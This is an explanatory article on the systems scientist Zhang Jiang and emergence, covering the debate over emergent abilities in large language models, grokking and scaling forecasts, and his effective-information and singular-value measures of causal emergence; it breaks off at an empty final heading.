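# Zhang Jiang on emergence in large language models

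## Who is Zhang Jiang, and what has he said about emergence in large models?

Zhang Jiang (张江) is a Chinese systems scientist who studies emergence, in which a whole system has properties or laws that its parts do not. He is a professor at Beijing Normal University and the founder of Swarma Club (集智俱乐部), a Chinese community that studies complex systems and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 his research group has worked mainly on how to measure emergence. The term spread through AI research at about the same time, after researchers reported that large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, had abilities that smaller models lacked. Zhang's work raises the question of whether the word means the same thing in both cases, but he has addressed this only briefly in print.

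Zhang earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate at Beijing Jiaotong University, finishing in 2006. He joined Beijing Normal University's School of Management in 2008, moved to its School of Systems Science in 2012 and became a full professor there in 2017. Beijing Normal University lists measuring emergence first among his research interests. The others are automatically modelling complex systems from data, how cities, organisms and firms change with size, flows through open networks, and machine learning on networks. He has also advised research institutes at the technology companies Tencent and Huawei.

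Swarma Club (2025) dates its founding to 2003 and describes itself as a "research institute without walls". Since 2008 its main activity has been running reading groups, each a series of weekly meetings in which members present papers to one another. It has run more than fifty. Members who register, usually for a fee, can watch the recordings afterwards, so the record most accessible to outsiders is often the group's announcement, a long text that includes a statement of purpose, a list of organisers and a reading list. Much of what connects Zhang with large models is in these announcements, but those with several organisers are weak evidence of his own views.

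### Emergence, levels and coarse-graining

A large language model is a neural network, a program made up of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the connections to make the next prediction slightly better. After many such steps, the network can continue almost any text, and with further training it can answer questions, translate and write computer code. Nobody writes a rule for translation into it, and no single connection contains one. Complexity science studies how simple parts form complicated wholes, so researchers in the field are interested in these models.

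The field's standard example is a flock of birds. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published a simulation in which each bird follows three rules: keep a small distance from its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and steer towards the middle of the nearby group. None of the rules mentions a flock, but the simulated birds gather into one, turn together, and close up again after passing an obstacle. The flock has its own shape and heading, which persist while individual birds change places inside it.

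One can describe such a flock at two levels. For 100 birds moving on a flat plane, the micro level takes 400 numbers, two for each bird's position and two for its velocity. A macro level might need only four, two for the flock's average position and two for its average velocity. The rule that turns the 400 numbers into four is a coarse-graining. It loses detail, since many different arrangements of birds have the same averages. An observer could choose a different macro description of the same flock, such as the number of birds in each square of a grid.

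The choice of coarse-graining has been important to Zhang's project from its beginning. In August 2021, he and others started a reading group on causal emergence. Swarma Club's announcement of the series, *因果涌现读书会启动* ("The causal emergence reading group begins"), illustrates the choice with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a reader finds different words depending on the scale at which they look. The organisers warned that a badly designed coarse-graining may miss the property of interest, and they expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to supply a general method for finding good ones.

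Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In weak emergence, which Mark Bedau set out in 1997, the macro pattern follows from the micro rules, but the only way to discover it is to work through the interactions step by step, as a simulation does. Reynolds's flock is an example. In strong emergence, the macro property does not follow from the micro facts even in principle, and in many versions it also has its own causal influence on the parts. Language models fit the weak sense far more easily, because a computer carries out every step of their operation, and anyone with the connection strengths, the input and enough time could in principle derive the output.

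Texts associated with Zhang differ slightly in how they define emergence. The organisers of the 2021 series defined it as macro properties or laws that cannot be reduced to the micro level, and wrote of new "causal arrows" that go beyond the micro dynamics, which is close to the strong sense of emergence. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues are more careful in a later Chinese digest of a survey article that Zhang co-wrote. They also define emergence by what the properties of individual components cannot fully explain, but add, following Bedau, that interactions between the components make many emergent phenomena intelligible. Their example of the macro level influencing the micro level is the price of fossil fuel, which results from the dealings of buyers and sellers and then affects what each of them decides to buy. They leave open whether such "downward causation" exists in the world or is only a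 convenient way of explaining things.

Yuan and colleagues are similarly cautious about causal emergence, in which a macro description captures stronger causal relations than the micro description it was made from. They argue that different coarse-grainings amount to different observers, so a sceptic can ask whether the result belongs to the system or to whoever chose the grouping. A fixed mathematical criterion for the best coarse-graining removes part of this difficulty, but some arbitrariness remains if several coarse-grainings satisfy it equally well. They say that the uniqueness of the answer needs more research. The same problem applies to a neural network, which has no obvious equivalent of the flock's average heading.

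### The record from 2021 to 2025

Zhang gave the opening lecture of the first causal emergence series on 14 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. According to the club's announcement, he was to review emergence in terms of micro and macro states, present life and self-awareness as a higher grade of emergence, and explain why combining machine learning with causal emergence might help account for them. The announcement treats neural networks as tools for studying other systems, not as systems in which something might itself emerge, and does not mention language models.

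No text or recording of a 2023 talk by Zhang on large language models has come to light, though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and one might expect such a talk from the founder of a complexity club. In July 2023 he published a book, *规模法则* ("Laws of Scale"). The *Publications* page of his website describes it as covering the simple power laws by which quantities in organisms, ecosystems, online communities, cities and companies change with the size of the system, and does not list language models among the cases. Despite the title, the book is not about the scaling laws of AI research, which are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power.

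Swarma Club took up the new models quickly, mostly in events credited to people other than Zhang Jiang. Swarma Club (2023) opened a reading group on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, on 21 September 2023, and named Yue Yutao, Shen Macheng and Xu Bowen as the organisers. Another series, "AI by Complexity", was closer to Zhang Jiang's own subject. Its opening session included a talk on large models as complex systems. Swarma Club lists the speaker as Zhang Zhang (张章), a doctoral student at the School of Systems Science, who is easy to confuse with Zhang Jiang because they have similar names and share a school. In the same session, Yang Mingzhe, a student who has published with Zhang Jiang on causal emergence, spoke about applying that theory to AI. These talks show that people close to Zhang Jiang were pursuing the question, but they are not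 his own statements.

Zhang launched the fourth causal emergence series with Yuan Bing and Lyu Aobo on 19 November 2023. Swarma Club opened the announcement by asking what consciousness is, whether anyone can measure it, and whether machines can produce it. The series itself dealt with information theory. The organisers reasoned that anyone who regards consciousness as emerging from brain activity first needs an account of emergence, and that two families of measures, one from consciousness research and one from the study of complex systems, grow out of the same concept of shared information. They did not say whether machines can produce consciousness.

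*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first substantial publication in the record, followed in December 2023. It reviews attempts to quantify emergence, and the journal *Entropy* published it in 2024. Zhang is joint first author and corresponding author of the nine-author survey, so he carries more responsibility for it than for a club announcement. He also reviewed the Chinese digest before it appeared.

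Large language models come up twice in the digest's account of the survey's argument. In the opening paragraphs, Yuan and colleagues ask how the first living cell emerged from colliding molecules, how the concept of "I" arises from the interactions of neurons, and how large neural language models suddenly show emergent abilities. On the last question they cite a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which introduced the term "emergent ability" for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Later they write that a quantitative theory of emergence might help with several large problems, including the origin of life, the new abilities of large neural networks, and the possible emergence of consciousness and free will in artificial systems.

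Both remarks state a hope for the theory without reporting a calculation on a language model. The first also groups together two different kinds of comparison. The cell and the "I" are wholes with something their parts lack, while Wei and colleagues compared whole models of different sizes. Their results therefore don't show whether any macro level inside the larger model has laws of its own. The survey takes the suddenness of the abilities as given and does not discuss the difference between the two kinds of comparison.

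Other passages are less directly relevant. Yuan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows when causal emergence occurs in a system, or how its measured strength varies with the system's main parameters. They think it reasonable to expect phase transitions, abrupt changes such as water freezing, as such a parameter shifts. If this held for neural networks, with size as the parameter, it would give sudden abilities a physical interpretation, but Yuan and colleagues do not apply the idea this way. They also note that people sometimes call a property emergent when they mean that it can develop through adaptation. This looser sense may fit language models best, because training resembles adaptation more than it resembles the fixed rules of a simulated flock. In discussing practical uses, they give typhoons, traffic jams and social unrest as examples of emergent patterns that a detector should catch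 early.

In the autumn of 2024 Zhang returned to the subject of consciousness, this time in connection with large models. Swarma Club (2024) announced that he would lead a reading group on integrated information theory, starting on 28 September. The theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in about 2004, identifies consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information and measures that capacity with a number, Φ (phi). The organisers asked whether large AI models can produce consciousness but did not answer. Yue Yutao chose the readings on machine consciousness. Zhang's recommendations, in the part on review articles, include one survey that discusses whether language models are conscious and another on tests for consciousness in machines, though recommending them does not mean he accepts their conclusions.

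The theory could not have settled the matter by direct calculation in any case, because finding Φ as originally defined means examining every possible way of dividing the system into parts, and the number of divisions grows exponentially with the system's size. According to the reading list, exact values can be computed only for very small model systems, and the list has a whole section on approximations. It also includes the open letter in which 124 scientists called the theory pseudoscience, and a reply by Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who developed the theory of causal emergence that Zhang builds on.

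Most recently, on 8 July 2025, Zhang, Gao Dehua, Xue Xiao and Zeng Li started a reading group on agent-based modelling, in which researchers fill a virtual environment with simulated individuals and watch what their interactions produce. Older simulations gave these individuals fixed rules, as Reynolds did with his birds. Newer ones let a language model decide what each individual says and does. Swarma Club lists emergent behaviour, meaning complex social phenomena that arise from the agents' interactions, among the distinctive features of such agents. Here each language model is a part, at the micro level, and the simulated society is the whole. This kind of emergence is much closer to that of the flock than to the abilities Wei and colleagues described, and finding it would not show that anything had emerged inside a single model.

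Of the texts that bear Zhang's name, the same announcement comes closest to discussing AI safety. It suggests that watching agents cooperate, compete and correct themselves could help researchers explain the models' strategies and motives, and guard against possibly irreversible risks, including safety and ethical ones. The wording is the club's, and the group has four organisers. An older text, the description of *走近2050* ("Approaching 2050"), a book that Swarma Club produced in 2016, is more hopeful. It mentions the fear that machines will conquer humanity, which was widespread after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and promises a picture of people and machines evolving together in harmony. Like the announcement, this is promotional copy, and the book is a collective work. No statement by Zhang himself on the risks of artificial general intelligence has been found.

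## Do large models gain abilities suddenly, or does the scoring make it look that way?

Before training a larger language model, its developers can predict fairly well how good it will be at guessing the next token, meaning a word or fragment of a word. They measure this with the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Among models of the same design, the loss falls as a power of the model's size. In its simplest form the scaling law is

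L(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If α were −0.1, each tenfold increase in N would multiply the loss by about 0.79, whether the model grew from one million parameters to ten million or from ten billion to a hundred billion. According to Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, the effect of scale on prediction follows such a trend over more than seven orders of magnitude.

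The loss curve shows no jump at any particular size, so the results on some tasks were surprising. OpenAI published GPT-3 in several sizes in 2020, starting at about 100 million parameters. The models did little better than guess at adding multi-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters, where scores rose sharply, even though the loss had fallen steadily across these sizes.

### The claim of 2022

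In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered cases of this kind from earlier work. They plotted each model family's scores against the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and looked for tasks on which the smaller models scored at chance and the larger ones did clearly better. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question and doesn't adjust the model's parameters for the task.

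| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling which sense a word has (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
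| Maths word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding 8-digit numbers, with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

For the last two rows, the table gives the model size at which writing out intermediate steps began to help. The amounts of training compute in the table differ by a factor of more than 25,000, so there is no general threshold at which models acquire abilities.

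The model size at which an ability appears can also vary for a single task. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. A model's failure at a task also did not reliably predict that larger models would fail. GPT-3's developers thought its failure at Word in Context might come from its architecture or its training objective, but a much larger PaLM model of the same general type later succeeded.

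### What a phase transition requires

Wei and colleagues called this pattern a phase transition, a term with stricter conditions in physics. For example, a bar of iron loses its magnetism when heated past about 770 °C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. The order parameter is the bar's magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' tiny magnets line up and is zero only above this temperature. The change must also sharpen as the system grows. In a very small sample, the magnetisation fades over a range of temperatures. The range narrows in larger samples, and a true break exists only in the limit of an infinitely large one. If the change stays gradual however large the sample, physicists call it a smooth crossover. A steep curve measured at only one sample size could be either a phase transition or a crossover.

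Model size could serve as a control parameter, but an imperfect one, because larger models usually get more computation as well. The threshold depends on the training data, but this matters little, since iron and nickel also lose their magnetism at different temperatures. The order parameter is a bigger problem. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that test accuracy cannot be one, because it reflects only the network's output, not how the network organises information internally.

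The sharpening condition is hard even to state for the 2022 curves. Size is already the control parameter in those curves, so there is no second quantity to increase while size passes through its critical value. Bi and colleagues also reject width, depth and parameter count as measures of system size, because changing them produces a different kind of system, whereas a longer bar of iron is more of the same material.

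In *Time, information and artificial intelligence*, the Stanford physicist Qi (2024) also wants an order parameter before deciding whether anything has changed qualitatively. A test score might work for a program with one task, but language models are general, so Qi proposes the complexity of the information that a machine takes in, processes and puts out. A search engine falls short on this measure because it only ranks pages that people wrote, despite doing an enormous amount of computation, and AlphaGo falls short because it handles only Go. In Qi's view, language models were the first machines to reach roughly human complexity at all three stages, and so crossed a critical point. This measure is closer to a physicist's order parameter than a test score is, but Qi does not calculate it for any model, so we can't yet check whether it changes abruptly.

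### The mirage critique

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling law. If the loss on a token is −log p, the probability of getting it right is p = exp(−L(N)), which rises smoothly as the model grows. An arithmetic test, however, usually gives a mark only if the whole answer is right. For an answer of K tokens,

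accuracy ≈ p^K = exp(−K(N/c)^α)

This treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent, but find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

If an answer is ten tokens long, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 gets the whole answer right with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. At 0.9 per token the figure is about 0.35, and at 0.99 it is about 0.90. When only fully correct answers count, the model appears to go from being unable to do the task to nearly mastering it. If the tester counts wrong tokens instead, the average number per answer falls from 5 to 1 to 0.1, and the early progress is visible. Small tests also hide early progress, because a model with an accuracy of 0.001 will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

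Multiple-choice grading has a similar effect. The model earns the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so its score on a question can stay at zero while the right option's probability rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways. They first had GPT-3 and its close relatives, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct each one, instead of by accuracy, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than jumping. They then went back to strict accuracy but used many more test questions. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

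Next they looked at published BIG-Bench results. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of 39 scoring methods. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They then rescored the multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, whose outputs were public, with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right option.

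Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improve gradually as they grow, but their score jumps if it counts only the pictures whose error falls below a chosen cut-off. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they had to get several answers right together to score.

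The evidence from the two dominant scoring methods is strong and probably accounts for most of the published cases, but it does not cover all of them. Outside researchers could not test Gopher and PaLM, which supply two rows of the table above, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks and because the intermediate steps of a long answer also suddenly became better than random. The Brier-score result helps explain the jumps on classification tasks more than those in intermediate steps.

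### Jumps that remain

One reply is that an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A computer program with one wrong symbol may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the critique fully dispelled the notion of emergence, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from the answer. The reply supports the claim that a model's usefulness can change abruptly, but not the claim that the change is unpredictable, since anyone tracking the accuracy of single tokens could have predicted it.

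A more serious reply is that some jumps remain under smoother scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which vary the initial parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. Researchers usually train a single model at each size, so they see a jump when one model happens to fall in the lower group and the next in the upper. Across all the networks, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

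They found a similar split in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a real language model. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news text with 10 per cent of MMLU questions mixed in. Some copies scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Much of the difference came from whether a copy had learned to reply with a valid option, but the split also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably scored around the guessing level or above.

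These results are evidence against both answers. Even with smoother scoring, a given model can really have or lack a skill. But size seems to affect mainly the chance of acquiring the skill, and some small models succeed at sizes well below those at which most do. The experiments used small networks and partly reset models because training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much.

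The mixture of training data can also cause a jump. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, added invented biographies to ordinary web text and tested how many facts from them a model could recall. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mixture or less, but about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent. With the mixture fixed, recall stayed near zero as model size increased, until a threshold where it climbed quickly above 60 per cent. More training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of the facts. The jumps also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure.

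Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. To minimise its total loss, a model should use each extra unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. The benefit of learning more about web text shrinks as the model grows, while the benefit of learning the biographies depends on their share of the mixture. A small model therefore does best to ignore the biographies until its size or their share passes the point at which learning them reduces the loss more. The change is abrupt even though the underlying quantities vary smoothly, and it is predictable because the critical share follows a power law in the model's size. Of the newer results, this is the closest to the 2022 claim, but it shows that a change can be sharp without being unpredictable, whereas the original idea combined the two.

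### Abrupt changes during training

Networks can also change suddenly during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as it formed induction heads. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The benefit the models got from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss. Loss is a continuous measure, so a strict pass mark cannot explain the change.

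The most closely studied case is grokking, or delayed generalisation. A network memorises its training examples quickly, fails on new examples for a long time, and then learns to solve those too while training continues unchanged. The usual tasks are simple, such as addition on a clock with p hours, where p is prime. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) mathematically derives three stages for two-layer networks. Learning is "lazy" at first, then the hidden units learn features independently, and finally they interact and learning shifts to the features still missing.

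Bi and colleagues used grokking to carry out the physicist's test properly. They treated the prime p as the size of the system, because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the network. Their control parameter was the share of all possible sums used in training, and their order parameter measured how strongly the network's internal activity concentrated in five main directions. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 shares, and measured each network at the end.

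The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper as the prime p grew. Curves of a standard statistic for different primes crossed near the same training share, about 0.39, or 0.42 in a finer follow-up with larger primes. The variation between runs peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it would have levelled off. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is continuous, like the loss of magnetism in iron, or discontinuous, like the freezing of water.

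*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) also reports a phase transition, but uses eight model scales as the system sizes, the kind of variable that Bi and colleagues reject. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) criticises existing studies for tracking isolated quantities without deriving their behaviour from a coarse-graining of the network's internal activity. Grokking is still the best evidence that a neural network can undergo something like a phase transition. But a two-layer network doing clock arithmetic is very far from a general language model, and nobody has tested the abilities listed in 2022 in an equivalent way.

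### Predicting the next ability

The dispute matters for AI safety because developers want to know about a dangerous ability before they train a model that has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sudden capabilities make planning difficult, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these capabilities are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes sudden capabilities as a problem for deployment and governance, especially if they include deception. When the mirage critique appeared, Stanford HAI suggested that it might end this concern.

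Later work only partly supports that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from several such studies that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

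The most promising result so far is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, start from the problem that a row of zeros from small models gives no trend to extend. They make the test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by blending its predictions with those of a stronger model. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score almost nothing without it, and more help has much the same effect as more scale. They therefore fit a single S-shaped curve, whose central term is

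β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the training computation or the parameter count, H is the amount of help and the βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as many would do on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy of 25.9 per cent, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests compared, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

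This supports the view that small models were improving even while their scores stayed at zero. Safety teams can also use the method to look for early signs of a known danger. But it requires an existing test, along with worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help. It cannot detect an ability that nobody has thought to test for, and Wei and colleagues had pointed out that people probably do not know the full range of tasks these models can do.

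Zhang Jiang takes no position on AI scaling laws, phase transitions in language models, or the mirage critique in any known text or recording. The survey he co-wrote, which took the suddenness for granted, came out several months after the critique first circulated. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence in larger models that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but the experiments behind that remark, like the 2022 cases, only compared models of different sizes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people had only ever used models large enough to acquire every ability easily. They would never have seen a jump between sizes, although the models would work in exactly the same way.

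## How does Zhang's theory measure emergence?

Zhang Jiang starts from the theory of causal emergence that Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published in 2013, which compares micro-level and macro-level descriptions of the same system. Yuan and colleagues explain the idea with a container of gas. The gas molecules collide so irregularly that physicists can describe them only with probabilities, but the gas's pressure and temperature obey short, exact equations. The present state therefore determines the next one more firmly at the macro level than at the micro level.

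### Effective information

Measuring this requires a list of the system's possible states and a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for each current state. The matrix below describes a system with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves at random among those three, and once in the fourth, it stays there.

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
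|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective information (EI) measures, in bits, how strongly the present state determines the next one when every present state is equally likely. For N states,

EI = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, p̄ⱼ is the average of column j, and entries of zero contribute nothing. A row adds more to the total the further it departs from the average row. If all the rows are identical, the present state makes no difference to what follows and EI is zero. It reaches its maximum, log₂N, when each state leads with certainty to a next state of its own. Randomness lowers it, and so does having several states that lead to the same place. A coarse-graining can raise EI only by removing one or both of these.

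The equal weights represent an experiment in which someone puts the system into each state equally often, instead of watching where it goes by itself. An observer who found the example system in state 4 would only ever see state 4, and would learn nothing about the other three rows. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* that with equal weights, EI depends only on the transition matrix, not on how often the system visits each state.

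In the example, every column averages 1/4. Each of the first three rows contributes 3 × 1/3 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the fourth contributes log₂4, or 2 bits. The average of the four is about 0.81 bits, out of a possible 2.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into one macro state, A, and call the fourth state B. A system in A stays in A, and a system in B stays in B. Each column of the new matrix averages 1/2 and each row contributes log₂2, so EI is 1 bit, the most that two states allow. This is about 0.19 bits higher than before, and Hoel and his co-authors call this gain causal emergence. The macro description leaves out where in A the system is, which was unpredictable anyway.

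Suppose one instead pairs state 1 with state 2, and state 3 with state 4. A system in the second pair is certain to stay there if it is in state 4, but has only a 1/3 chance of staying if it is in state 3. Averaging over the two states in each pair gives an EI of about 0.08 bits, far below the micro level's 0.81. The 2013 theory therefore requires a search for the grouping with the highest EI. Four states allow only 15 groupings, but ten allow 115,975, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

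### Learning the coarse-graining from data

For most real systems, researchers also have no transition matrix, only a series of measurements. In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, Zhang and Liu (2022) trained neural networks to find both the coarse-graining and the macro level's laws from such data.

Suppose the data contain p numbers for each moment. A reversible neural network first converts them into p new numbers, so no information is lost. The method then keeps q of these as the macro state and discards the rest. A second network learns to predict the macro state one step later. To turn this into a prediction of the micro state, which is all p original quantities, a decoder fills the discarded places with random numbers and runs the reversible network backwards. Zhang and Liu proved that everything the prediction carries over from the present state has to pass through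 the macro dynamics, hence the name "squeezer".

Training reduces the error of that final micro-level prediction. Without this requirement there would be an easy way to cheat: a coarse-graining could send every micro state to the same value, and the macro level would then be perfectly predictable and quite useless. Zhang and Liu train the system separately for each q and choose the one with the largest gain in EI per dimension,

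gain = EI(macro)/q − EI(micro)/p

They divide EI by the number of dimensions because it otherwise tends to grow with the number of variables. For continuous quantities, they calculate EI from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the network's output, with a width equal to the network's typical error.

One of their tests used a simulated weight on a spring. Its true state is two numbers, position and velocity, but the squeezer received four, a noisy reading of both from each of two sensors. The second sensor subtracted whatever random error the first one added. The squeezer recovered the true position and velocity and the law connecting them, while an ordinary network with the same number of parameters did not. The gain per dimension peaked at q = 2, the correct number of dimensions. The test favours the method, because adding the two readings cancels the noise exactly, so a perfect macro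 description exists. In another test, an eight-state version of the example above, the squeezer grouped the seven wandering states and kept the eighth separate.

Zhang and Liu acknowledge that the method works only on small data sets, and that how it groups variables stays hidden inside the reversible network. The method is also limited in that it uses EI only after training, to compare values of q. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) presents a later version, NIS+, that changed this. According to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), NIS+ searches for the macro description by maximising its EI, and the resulting models tend to cope better with data unlike their training data.

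### Singular values instead of a search

The 2024 theory starts from reversibility instead of a search for a coarse-graining. Zhang and colleagues call a system dynamically reversible if a valid transition matrix exists that takes every state back to the one before it. They prove that this is possible only if each state leads with certainty to a different next state. Such matrices also have the highest possible EI, so Zhang and colleagues use closeness to reversibility as a measure of causal strength.

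They calculate it from the matrix's singular values. Multiplying a list of state probabilities by the transition matrix gives the probabilities one step later, and the singular values measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks such lists along independent directions. If a singular value is zero, the matrix erases all differences in that direction. In the four-state example, starting in state 1, 2 or 3 gives the same probabilities after one step. Three states have two independent differences among them, so two singular values are zero. The matrix fully preserves the distinction between the group of three and state 4, and the other two singular values are both 1.

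The measure of reversibility is

Γ = σ₁^α + σ₂^α + … + σ_N^α

where the σs are the singular values and α lies between 0 and 2. Low values of α make Γ more sensitive to states that duplicate one another, and high values make it more sensitive to randomness. Zhang and colleagues usually set α to 1, which simply adds up the singular values. Γ can be at most N, and only a reversible matrix reaches that. If r of the singular values are above zero, the degree of causal emergence is

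ΔΓ = Γ × (1/r − 1/N)

The degree of emergence is the amount by which the average singular value rises when the zeros are left out. In the example, Γ is 2, r is 2 and N is 4, so the average rises from 0.5 to 1, giving a degree of emergence of 0.5. This figure is not in bits, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.19.

Real matrices contain noise and seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so a researcher must choose a threshold and ignore the values below it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of four on-off switches, which has 16 states. Four singular values were above zero, and the degree of emergence was 0.75. After they added random noise to the matrix, a threshold of 0.2 still separated four large values from the rest, and the degree of emergence fell to 0.69. The gap between large and small values was clear in this network. In a system without a clear gap,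 the result would depend on the threshold chosen.

Zhang and colleagues describe the new theory and the search for maximum EI as equivalent. Their evidence is that log₂Γ and EI rise together in many simulated matrices, and that both methods give the same macro states in Hoel's standard examples. Their theorem proves a weaker relationship. For α = 1, it places EI between log₂Γ − log₂N and 2 log₂Γ, a range of −1 to 2 bits in the four-state example.

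The two theories disagree if we change the example slightly. Suppose the system moves at random between states 1 and 2, or between states 3 and 4, but never crosses from one pair to the other. Grouping the states into these pairs again gives a perfectly predictable macro level. But EI is now 1 bit at both levels, so by the 2013 measure nothing has emerged, and the gain in the original example depends on the two groups being of unequal size. The singular values are still 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the degree of emergence is still 0.5. The theories agree again if we divide EI by its maximum, log₂N, a version that Zhang and colleagues also discuss. The singular-value measure seems better here, since the paired system has just as much useless detail to remove as the original.

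The theory is hard to apply to large systems because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty on-off switches have more than a million states, and their transition matrix has about a trillion entries. Such a matrix is also difficult to estimate from data. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025), also from Zhang's group, extends the approach to systems with continuous states and Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues admit that without a coarse-graining the measure is abstract and does not capture the usual idea that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

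### Dependence on the chosen grouping

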